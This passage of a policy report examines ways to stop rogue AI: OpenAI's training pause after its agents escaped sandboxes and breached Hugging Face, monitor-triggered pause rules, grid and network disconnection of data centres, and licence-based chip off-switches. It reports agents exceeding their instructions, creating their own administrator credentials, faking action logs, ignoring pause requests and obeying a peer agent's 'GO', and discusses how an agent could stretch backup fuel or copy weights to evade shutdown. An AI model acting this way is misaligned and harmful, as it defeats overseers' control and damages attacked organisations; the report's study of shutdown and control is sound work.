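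OpenAI reacted faster the second time. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to pause training more widely to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had overstepped their instructions on federal websites over the summer. If OpenAI stopped one run on the 20th and the rest on the 25th, most of its frontier training was paused for about six days.

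OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. The agents escaped sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before restarting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access blocked, and that the company announced this three weeks later, on 23 October.

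### Stopping by default

After July, OpenAI designed a layered response that begins with an AI monitor, which reads each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. The company now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. When the monitor flags something, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Those responders may end the experiment at once, and they are expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. Its stated "end goal" is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" (*The Hugging Face incident and the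 road ahead*, 2026).

Under the 30-minute rule, staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. If responders had applied the rule to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

Whoever sets the threshold for an automatic stop in effect authorises it in advance, for cases they have not seen. OpenAI says it is developing thresholds based on severity and will clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, but its August documents do not name the posts that will hold these powers. There is a good case for separating the power to stop from the power to restart. Whoever is on duty at night must be able to order a stop, while a restart can wait for someone senior who did not build the system and has no deadline that depends on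 restarting it. So far, OpenAI has decided for itself when to restart. It told the Associated Press in September that it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

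Wrongly pausing an internal test wastes some computing time and annoys a researcher, so OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms, provided that staff do not get used to dismissing them without checking. If the same rule applied to a model with millions of users, a false alarm would be far more disruptive, and anyone who learned how to trigger the alarm could shut the model down at will.

Missed alarms are the bigger worry. Axios reports that when Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. An automatic shutdown triggered by that monitoring would not have activated for those 20 attacks. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had already improved the monitor's ability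 to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in that incident, so only a new incident can test it properly.

Agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR found faked results of agents' actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently small trials. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record. The agents did not seem inclined to fake their chains of thought, so a monitor that reads those has an advantage for now.

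Asking the agents to stop would not have been wise either. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation. Another complained that its peers had ignored requests to pause. An agent that accepts permission from an unverified source also has no reliable way to recognise a genuine stop order. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

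### Would withdrawing credentials have been enough?

One possible lesson from July is that a general power to shut down AI would have been useless, and that people needed only to withdraw the particular credentials the agents were using. The best evidence is Hugging Face's response. The company cut off access and replaced credentials without switching off any AI model or needing to know who the attacker was. Commercial products already work this way, including the MuleSoft switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs.

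A broad shutdown could have hurt the defence. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. An order that took all frontier models offline would have left other defenders unable to use them too, and not all defenders have a substitute ready.

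OpenAI's experience, by contrast, suggests that revoking credentials is not enough. It revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July and brought the rebuilt service online early the next day. Within 48 hours agents had found another route to the internet, and they later set up a new message board without logging in. Fourteen user access tokens that an agent found in a public dataset opened the way into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not issued these tokens and could not have revoked them. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model found leftover key material that let them create new administrator credentials at will, so revoking those credentials one at a time would have achieved little.

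Keeping ExploitGym switched off after the outage would have prevented the July attack, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after 7 July. That step is broader than withdrawing credentials but much narrower than shutting down a model, let alone an industry, and OpenAI already had the power to take it. The incident is therefore weak evidence for the shutdown powers that members of Congress have since proposed, though it doesn't count against them in a case where the developer refuses to act.

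### The limits of companies' own accounts

Most of the intervals given here rely on OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face's records and METR's reading of the transcripts both support 13 July as the day the agents lost access, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the times of the alert, the stop or the later shutdowns. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could redact non-public information. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already published, and the seventh was added at OpenAI's request. They also agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned fixes. The investigators had six days on site. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent inquiries to examine root causes and whether the fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

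METR disclosed that it took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. It was concerned about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and admits that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. Because the transcripts were so long, METR left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

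Nobody can work out a failure rate from these cases, because they include only the incidents that someone noticed. While reviewing its models' activity since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. That number will depend on how thoroughly OpenAI searched as well as on what the agents did, so a company that searched less thoroughly would appear safer.

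The developers also had less to lose by stopping than by withdrawing a product. They halted tests, training runs and an unreleased model, and OpenAI describes even that as costly. The only frontier product shut down for all users was Fable 5, in June, and that took a government order.

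## Cutting power and network connections to a data centre

OpenAI and Anthropic could halt their own agents because they controlled the machines the agents ran on. If a developer refuses to act, or has no control over the copy causing trouble, the obvious fallback is to cut the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities could not lawfully cut power fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Colgan, the lead author, is a political scientist at Brown University.

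The white paper covers only authority inside the United States, and only the sites where frontier models are in active use. These sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the ones where developers train models.

### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in six levels and put the power cut last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

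| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect voluntarily from the network, or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
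| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Someone misses a path, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

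OpenAI's trouble in July was on the first two rungs, so the incident says nothing about the bottom half of the table.

The upper rungs might all fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or because people cannot agree in time that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all of these problems by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

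Their main scenario falls well short of a threat to civilisation, which might lead officials to ignore the legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model's weights, fine-tunes the model for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' machines. The model's developer has no operational control over the agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

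Parts of this scenario have happened. OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts in July, and METR found faked results in some of their transcripts. But the scenario still includes a firm that leases the space and a manager who runs the building, and either can switch off the machines once they believe the warning. Outsiders need to take the last step of cutting the power only if both refuse, cannot be reached or have been deceived.

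### Why the law is slow

A utility can usually disconnect a customer without notice if the customer's equipment creates an electrical hazard nearby, such as faulty wiring that might start a fire. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or a computing facility whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away. A utility that cut the power anyway could face lawsuits from every tenant in the building.

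If the firms involved will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. They call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". They identify five ways a court order could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, the site's backup power, and uncertainty about the law and which institution should act. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

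A dispute over the power supply of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives some idea of how long a contested case can take. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI on 14 April 2026 over gas turbines that it says lack air-pollution permits. Six and a half months later, on 30 October, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, but the court had still not ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). An emergency case could move faster, because this judge was not asked for a same-day decision and judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day. The judge would still need a defendant, an address and some evidence, which are hard to obtain when an AI agent is falsifying the logs.

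The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing partly that such lawsuits can threaten national security and noting that the Pentagon and other agencies rely on AI tools (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). An official who wanted to shut down a frontier data centre might therefore face opposition from another department.

### What happens when the grid connection goes

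Data centres are built to keep running when grid power fails. Batteries take over at once and typically carry the load for a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators run until their fuel is gone, and operators usually arrange for tankers to bring more.

The time until the generators run out of fuel is the amount in the tanks divided by the rate at which they burn it. Suppose a 20-megawatt site has 250,000 litres of diesel. A large generator burns very roughly 250 litres for each megawatt-hour, so the site uses 5,000 litres an hour and lasts 50 hours. If whoever controls the site switches off nine-tenths of the load and runs only as many generators as the rest requires, the same fuel lasts about 500 hours, or nearly three weeks. These figures are illustrative, and real sites vary a good deal, but they show that an agent able to decide which machines stay on could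 make the fuel last much longer.

Colgan and colleagues say that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when their grid connection was severed. This can happen on a large scale in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. *Flexing their intelligence* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that a transmission line fault in Ashburn in July 2026 prompted data centres to switch to backup power, and more than 3 gigawatts of demand left the grid almost instantly. That is about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Two years earlier, a line fault in the same region had caused dozens of data centres to stop drawing about 1.5 gigawatts from the grid.

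Those sites had stopped drawing power from the grid, but their computers were still running. If an authority cut a site's supply, a meter reading of zero would therefore not prove that the AI had stopped.

The Ashburn fault also shows a danger of cutting off many data centres at once. Generators have to match demand from moment to moment, and when several gigawatts of demand vanish, voltage and frequency rise and can trip other equipment. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that policy has to address how data centres behave on the grid as well as what they cost. If an emergency order covered a whole region, grid operators would need to stagger the disconnections, which takes time and involves more people.

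Some companies are building data centres with power supplies that a utility cannot cut off. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data centre in West Texas with no grid connection, and that Microsoft and Chevron are developing another, of about 2 gigawatts, some 30 miles away. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The turbines in the xAI lawsuit are in Mississippi, about a mile across the state line from the data centre they supply in Tennessee. According to the NAACP's complaint, there are at least 27 of them, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. They would keep running if the data centre were disconnected from the Tennessee grid.

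Most private gas plants store little fuel on site and depend on a pipeline, so closing a valve could stop one sooner than a diesel generator would run out of fuel. But the gas company would face the same questions about its legal authority as an electricity utility, and closing a valve too far upstream would also cut off homes and other businesses.

A model that serves the public may stay available even if one data centre loses power or its network connections. When a site stops responding, the developer's software sends requests to copies of the model elsewhere, so the cut may only slow the service. A training run is harder to move, because engineers would need thousands of closely connected accelerators free at another site.

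### Texas already has a law for disconnecting large loads

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, comes closest to a working model for remote disconnection. It applies to large electricity users, generally those with a demand of at least 75 megawatts. Sites of that size that connect after 2025 must have equipment or procedures that allow their load to be curtailed during "firm load shed", when the grid operator orders power cuts because supply can no longer meet demand. Texas reached that stage in February 2021, when millions of people lost power during a winter storm.

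The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, instructs the transmission utilities to shed load, and they then disconnect the customer or have it reduce its demand. In an emergency, ERCOT can also have large users switch to backup generation if they have enough of it. A separate, voluntary programme pays large users to reduce demand when they have notice of a shortage. The state's Public Utility Commission sets the details by regulation.

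The statute leaves the technical protocol to ERCOT and the utilities and does not prescribe how they should authenticate a command. They already have control rooms, dedicated communication links and staff who know one another. North American reliability standards also require anyone who receives a spoken operating instruction to repeat it back and wait for confirmation. This catches errors such as a misheard substation name, but it gives much less protection against an impostor, who can also confirm the repetition.

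Several parts of this arrangement would be useful in an AI emergency. The state decides before a crisis who may give the order, the utility knows where the site is and how to disconnect it, and the owner accepts that it may be disconnected as a condition of getting connected. Colgan and colleagues find that all of these are missing or uncertain for AI. A legislature could copy the arrangement without new technology.

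The Texas law, however, is meant to relieve the grid. A data centre that switches to its generators and carries on computing gives ERCOT the relief it needs, but in an AI emergency the same response would count as a failed shutdown. Operators are also getting practice at leaving the grid without stopping work. NRG Energy estimates that a large Texas data centre can avoid $33.4 million in transmission charges by going off the grid for one hour a year, if it correctly predicts the hour of highest demand. Some sites power down for that hour and others run their generators, according to Latina Lista's *Why Do Data Centers Get a Grid Discount That We Can't?* (2026).

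The Texas law's trigger and threshold are also poorly suited to shutting down an AI agent. ERCOT can order load shedding because electricity is short, but not because software is dangerous, and it has no expertise in judging software. The 75-megawatt threshold is also far more power than one agent needs. A server with eight leading accelerators draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, so a site at the threshold could run several thousand such servers, while one copy of a model may need only one or a few. The leased machines in the Brown scenario could easily sit in a building too small for the law to cover. The off-grid sites in West Texas are big enough, but they have no utility connection to cut.

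### Isolating a site from the internet

An agent without a network connection can keep computing, but it can't attack a hospital or copy itself to another building. Isolation is also easier to reverse than a power cut because the machines stay on, and it preserves their records for investigators. The difficulty is finding every connection.

A large data centre has fibre-optic cables from several carriers, which enter the building by different routes so that digging in one place cannot cut them all. In a colocation building, each tenant may choose its own carriers. Tenants also run private cables to one another and to cloud providers, and some have separate mobile or satellite links so that engineers can reach their machines when the main network fails. Traffic may also pass through an internet exchange, where many networks connect directly. No single company outside the building controls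 all these connections, and the data centre's operator may not know about every wireless link.

If officials have to compel the disconnection from outside, they must identify each company, persuade it that the order is genuine and tell it exactly which connections to close. If ten companies each had an independent 95% chance of closing the right connections in time, the chance that all ten would succeed is about 60%. One remaining link may be enough for the agent, although a slow one would hamper a large transfer.

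Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for cutting a data centre's power and network connections as ill-suited, untested or both. Section 706 of the Communications Act, for example, lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. A rogue agent extorting consulting fees would not easily meet that condition, and a president who invoked the section to disconnect one data centre would be claiming a very broad power for a narrow purpose.

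All of this is simpler if someone inside cooperates. The building's operator can unplug a tenant's network cables or switch off the circuit that feeds its racks, downstream of the batteries and generators. Many data centres also have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires and electrical accidents, that disconnects a whole room from both the grid and its backup supply. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thinks one building could be easy to stop, is right about the physical task. The Brown paper describes what happens when the person who could press the button refuses. A simpler reform than new powers over the grid would be to require operators to keep someone on duty who can isolate a particular tenant's machines, and to protect them from liability when they act on a valid order. This would not help against a complicit operator.

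### Options for a rogue AI that has spread worldwide

If an AI had copied itself to computers in many countries, disconnecting one data centre would achieve little. Vermeer explored three drastic technical options for that situation in a preliminary paper for RAND.

One option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere. This produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces damaging currents in power lines and electronics over a very wide area. In 1962, a mild pulse from a US test called Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out street lights in Hawaii some 1,400 kilometres away. Radiation from the test later disabled several satellites. A pulse strong enough to destroy data centres would also damage the grid, along with the water pumps, hospitals and telephones that rely on it. A nuclear-armed state that saw the launch might think a war had started. Some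 of the computers would probably survive, since shielding can protect them and nobody would know where every copy of the AI was.

Shutting down the global internet would do less physical damage, but economies depend on it for payments, logistics, medical records and much of their telephone traffic. It would also cut off the people trying to coordinate the response. The internet has no central operator who could turn it off, so thousands of networks in rival states would have to stop exchanging traffic and stay disconnected until someone had found and removed every copy of the AI. A country that reconnected early would gain an economic advantage and might allow the AI to spread again.

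Vermeer's remaining option is to use specialised "tool AI" against the rogue system. This avoids deliberately wrecking infrastructure, but the tool would have to enter other people's computers to find the rogue AI. It could disable unrelated systems by mistake, and its makers would have to be confident that they could stop it afterwards. A rogue AI more capable than the tool might also subvert the tool.

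None of these looks like a plan a government could responsibly rely on. They are mostly useful for judging how much it is worth spending to catch an escaped system while it is still in a few known buildings. Gruetzemacher advises investing beforehand in systems that are harder to attack, which is much cheaper than any of these plans and has benefits even if no AI ever escapes.

### When a slow or partial cut still helps

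Cutting the power can still be useful even though it is slow, if people can notice the problem, obtain an order and wait for the backup power to run out before the agent can find suitable computers and copy itself to them. Colgan and colleagues confine their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against one that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

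Sending one terabyte of model weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. An agent that already has access to suitable servers elsewhere could therefore copy its weights to them long before 50 hours of diesel ran out. But many systems couldn't move this way. Accelerators are expensive, and their owners usually notice unauthorised use. An agent that reaches its model through an API has no access to the weights. A training run that fills an entire data centre can't continue on a few rented machines.

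In those cases, a delay of two or three days is tolerable if the alternative is another month of damage. The agent in the Brown scenario operates for several weeks before anyone notices it. Authorities could make the delay more predictable by blocking diesel deliveries, but they would need legal power for that as well, and would have to let fuel through for any hospital or emergency service that shared the site.

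Cutting off only half the machines would probably still slow an operation like the July attack by about 700 agents, giving defenders more time to replace stolen credentials. The benefit is hard to predict, because whoever controls the remaining machines can drop routine work and keep the attack running at full speed. The data centre's other tenants would lose service even if the agent kept running.

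The order of the cuts also matters. If the utility disconnects the grid first, the change to backup power may alert the agent while it still has a working network connection. If the network is disconnected first, the agent still has electricity but cannot send anything out of the building, and the power can go off later, when the backup fuel runs out. An engineer then has to remove or isolate the agent's files before the building reopens, because servers often restart automatically when power returns and the agent may restart with them.

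## Off-switches built into AI chips

A lock built into an AI chip would work no matter who supplied the electricity, and even if nobody knew where the chip was. It could also stop a system from restarting when the power returned. Nobody has made such a chip, but engineers have described several designs. They differ most in what the chip does when it receives no message.

### A stop command or an expiring licence

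One kind of chip would run normally until it received a signed stop command. Honest users would never notice the mechanism, and their chips would keep working if the network connection broke. But a disconnected chip could not receive the stop command either, so anyone determined to keep it running would only have to block the command, perhaps by unplugging a cable.

The other kind would need a licence that expires, so unplugging the cable would guarantee a shutdown once the licence ran out. Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", a term for controls such as the train handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. The danger with this kind is a false shutdown, which an attacker could cause by delaying genuine licences for long enough, without forging anything.

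Someone who stole the signing key could shut down other people's chips in a system that uses stop commands, or keep banned chips running in one that uses licences. To shut down everyone else's chips under a licence system, an attacker would have to destroy the key and all its backups.

### From random number to running chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch consists of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the AI chip. Each block works independently and controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

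A block first generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies slightly with electrical noise. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signed reply is the licence, which the owner feeds back into the chip.

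The block then checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit, so the owner cannot replace it by reprogramming the chip. The nonce guards against replays, and Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one already licensed at about 1 in 10²⁵.

A valid licence adds a fixed amount to the usage allowance, a counter inside the block. Each operation the block performs subtracts one. When the counter reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations fail.

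The counter starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. An agent whose machines lost power could not use them again unless the authoriser signed new licences. However, every honest data centre would also need new licences before it could resume work after an ordinary blackout.

Because the allowance is measured in operations, a licence has no fixed expiry date. One that lasts a week at full load lasts two weeks at half load. An operator who expected the authority to refuse a renewal could leave some chips switched on but idle and use their allowances later. The authority could calculate how much computing was left, but not when it would run out.

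### Why thousands of blocks

Petrie uses redundancy to reverse the usual advantage of attackers, who need only one attack on a computer to succeed. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add roughly 0.5% to the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator.

The main opponent he has in mind is a secret, non-state project with perhaps $1 billion to spend on unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Such a group might try to make the licence check misfire by disturbing the chip's voltage or using a laser, but these methods are unreliable even against one circuit. An attacker who could succeed 99% of the time on each block would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of succeeding on 1,000 independent blocks at once. Physically editing the circuits would be even slower, because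 each chip would need thousands of precise alterations to features too small for most editing tools.

However, an attacker could open every block on every chip if the blocks share a flaw, such as an error in the licence-checking logic, a weakness in the signature method or a backdoor inserted during manufacture. Petrie therefore wants several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use a permanent counter in place of random numbers, others would use shared secret keys, and a few would avoid cryptography and instead have each licence reveal pieces of a long stored secret. The last kind is fairly weak, since he estimates that an attacker who had recorded five years of licences could guess a new one in about a year. He also proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check for backdoors.

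Redundancy also makes a chip more likely to stop working for an honest user. If a chip needs all 10,000 of its blocks, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips will fail for this reason alone. That may be tolerable, since accelerators already break down for other reasons, and Petrie expects the industry's normal methods for catching faulty circuits to work here too. But the acceptable failure rate per block is very low, and confirming that a design achieves it would require manufacturing the chip.

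### What exists and what does not

Petrie presents a design without a prototype or simulation results. He bases his size estimates on small circuits published by other engineers, including a random number generator of about 70 transistors and a signature processor of under 9,000 logic gates. These circuits make it plausible that a block would be small, but they don't show whether thousands of blocks would fit into a modern accelerator without slowing it down. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the physical layout.

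Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 sorts twenty hardware mechanisms into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Suspending a cloud customer; inspecting a data centre |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on customers who rent computing |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Embedded off-switches |
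| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a product | Several states jointly signing permission for a training run |

Ansari says that nobody has fabricated Petrie's design or FlexHEG, or tested either against physical attack. FlexHEG is a proposal to seal each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that enforces the rules. He grades remote disablement as requiring R&D technically but speculative politically, because countries that import chips would not want a foreign government to be able to switch off their chips. His grades are his own reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have got further in private.

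He also distinguishes three kinds of adversary. A company trying to avoid licence fees will mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing techniques can address. Well-funded non-state groups can attack the chip physically, but only selectively. States can take chips apart in specialist laboratories, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, so the greater danger is that they tamper with the design or the factory.

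Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per block is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. He is probably right that circuits to detect voltage tampering would need more. He also worries that an attacker could recover a secret by measuring the chip's power use, but Petrie's main block holds no secret. Even if every block tripled in size, 10,000 of them would add only 1.5% to an H100's transistor count, so space does not seem to be the main obstacle.

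Ansari does not think the lock has to be perfect. Breaking it should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying, and if a state breaks it, inspectors should be able to find evidence later. This is a sensible standard for a treaty whose members expect regular inspections. It is much less useful in an emergency, because evidence of tampering found a month later comes too late to stop the model.

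### One hour or seven days

To compare short licences with long ones, suppose that every licence lasts for a time *T* at full load, that each chip renews when its licence runs out, and that the renewals are evenly staggered. The time left on the chips' licences is then spread evenly between zero and *T*. If the issuer stops signing licences, a fraction *t*/*T* of the chips will have stopped after a time *t*. Half will have stopped by *T*/2, and all of them by *T*.

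| | One-hour licences | Seven-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| Half the chips stop after | 30 minutes | 3.5 days |
| All the chips stop after | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Chips stopped by the end of a six-hour fault at the issuer | All | 3.6% |
| Signatures needed each second, for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each | About 278,000 | About 1,650 |

The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about 58 hours. If an authority had refused all licence renewals from the first minute, seven-day licences would have stopped only about a third of the attackers' chips by the end. One-hour licences would have stopped all of them on the first morning.

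Suppose a bad software update accidentally makes the issuer reject every request for six hours. A missing licence has the same effect on a chip whether the issuer refused it deliberately or broke down. With one-hour licences, every chip that depends on this issuer stops within the hour and stays off for at least another five. With seven-day licences, about 36,000 chips in a million stop. The true number would be somewhat higher, because any chip that restarts during the fault begins with an allowance of zero, however long its last licence was.

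Training is more fragile than the 3.6% suggests, since a run usually needs all its chips at once. In a run on 10,000 chips with staggered seven-day licences, one licence expires roughly every minute. Without spare chips, the run would halt almost as soon as the issuer failed.

Operators can protect themselves against outages by renewing licences early, but this delays a deliberate shutdown by the same amount. If every chip renews with three days left on a seven-day licence, an outage of up to three days stops only the chips that restart. During its first three days, a deliberate refusal to renew would also stop only those chips.

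Combining licences with stop commands looks better than relying on very short licences. A chip could hold a seven-day licence and also obey a signed stop command. Connected chips would stop within minutes, and disconnected chips would stop after a week of full use. But this would bring back the risk of a forged stop command, so the authority would need separate sets of keys for stopping and licensing.

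Short licences also make the issuer a bigger target. Nobody can consider 278,000 requests a second individually, so an automated service would have to sign them, with its keys always in use. Petrie recommends quorum signatures and different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a theft or a fault.

### Firmware and the chips already sold

Before proposing the embedded blocks, Petrie suggested a quicker version that relies on firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. The owner would still exchange a nonce for a signed licence, but the chip's existing security features would check it. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip does not need a permanent connection, and the owner can carry the messages by other means.

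Ansari describes a RAND version of the off-switch in which an accelerator without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance, so an hour's work would take more than four days. This would nearly shut down a commercial service, but engineers could still log in to find out what had gone wrong. Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor features when customers pay for them, is a commercial precedent.

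The H100 already has some of the necessary parts, including keys that Nvidia sets permanently at the factory and a start-up check that accepts only signed firmware. Nvidia built these features for clouds where several customers share machines. RAND warns, in a passage Ansari quotes, that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A firmware lock also has a few points where one successful attack defeats it, which led Petrie to spread the check over thousands of blocks.

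Firmware matters mainly for chips already in use, because nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. Every frontier model so far has run on chips without these blocks. A firmware update could reach many of these chips, but only if their owners installed it. Large cloud providers would probably comply with a legal duty to install it, but a smuggler or a hostile state would keep the old version.

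New chips with locks would eventually outnumber the old ones. Petrie cites Emberson and Owen, who found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, chips without locks would hold half of the total after ten months and about a sixteenth after forty. But the old chips would be as powerful as ever, and anyone planning to evade the lock would look for them first. Whether a sixteenth of the world's supply is enough to be dangerous depends on how efficiently people can train and run models by then.

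The forty months would also start late. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If development began in April 2026, the mechanisms would be widely deployed some time between late 2031 and 2034. On Ansari's pessimistic assumptions, advanced chipmaking and distributed training will have spread too far by about 2032 for the countries that now dominate production to impose a standard design. His optimistic date is 2036. An embedded off-switch therefore could not help in a crisis in the next few years, and it could come too late if work on it begins only after such a crisis.

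### Nvidia, China and the H20

In May 2025 Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act*, a bill to make exported AI chips harder to smuggle. It called for mechanisms that could verify a chip's location. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, it would also have told the Commerce Department to assess further mechanisms, including ones that could slow a chip down or switch it off.

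On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful accelerator that the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator referred to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that there was one. The Chinese government also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so it had another reason to cast doubt on the H20. Still, the episode shows how early such proposals can cause political trouble, since the Chinese government was using them against Nvidia before Congress had passed any.

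Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objection in a blog post a few days later. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent vulnerability that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a backdoor for American law enforcement, which the government abandoned after strong criticism. Reber accepted software that lets users monitor their own machines, provided they choose to use it.

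The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that location checks need none of the features Nvidia fears. Software on the chip would answer a signal from a known server, and the signal's travel time would show the chip's position to within about 50 miles. The check would not reveal what the chip was computing or interfere with its work. Companies would keep the data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and accuses the industry of delaying because it profits from sales wherever the chips end up.

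This is a good answer on location, but it does not support an emergency off-switch. CAIS Action Fund says it does not want kill switches in chips either, so anyone who does want one has to defend a power that the bill's supporters reject.

Petrie's design offers a partial defence. A licence can add to a block's allowance but gives no access to the owner's data, and the block stores no secret for a hacker to steal. The nonces must leave the building, though, and Petrie admits that even this small flow of data may worry owners of computers deliberately kept offline. Reber's point about a permanent vulnerability is harder to answer, because whoever controls the licensing keys can disable every chip that depends on them. Dividing the keys among several governments makes abuse harder but doesn't remove that power.

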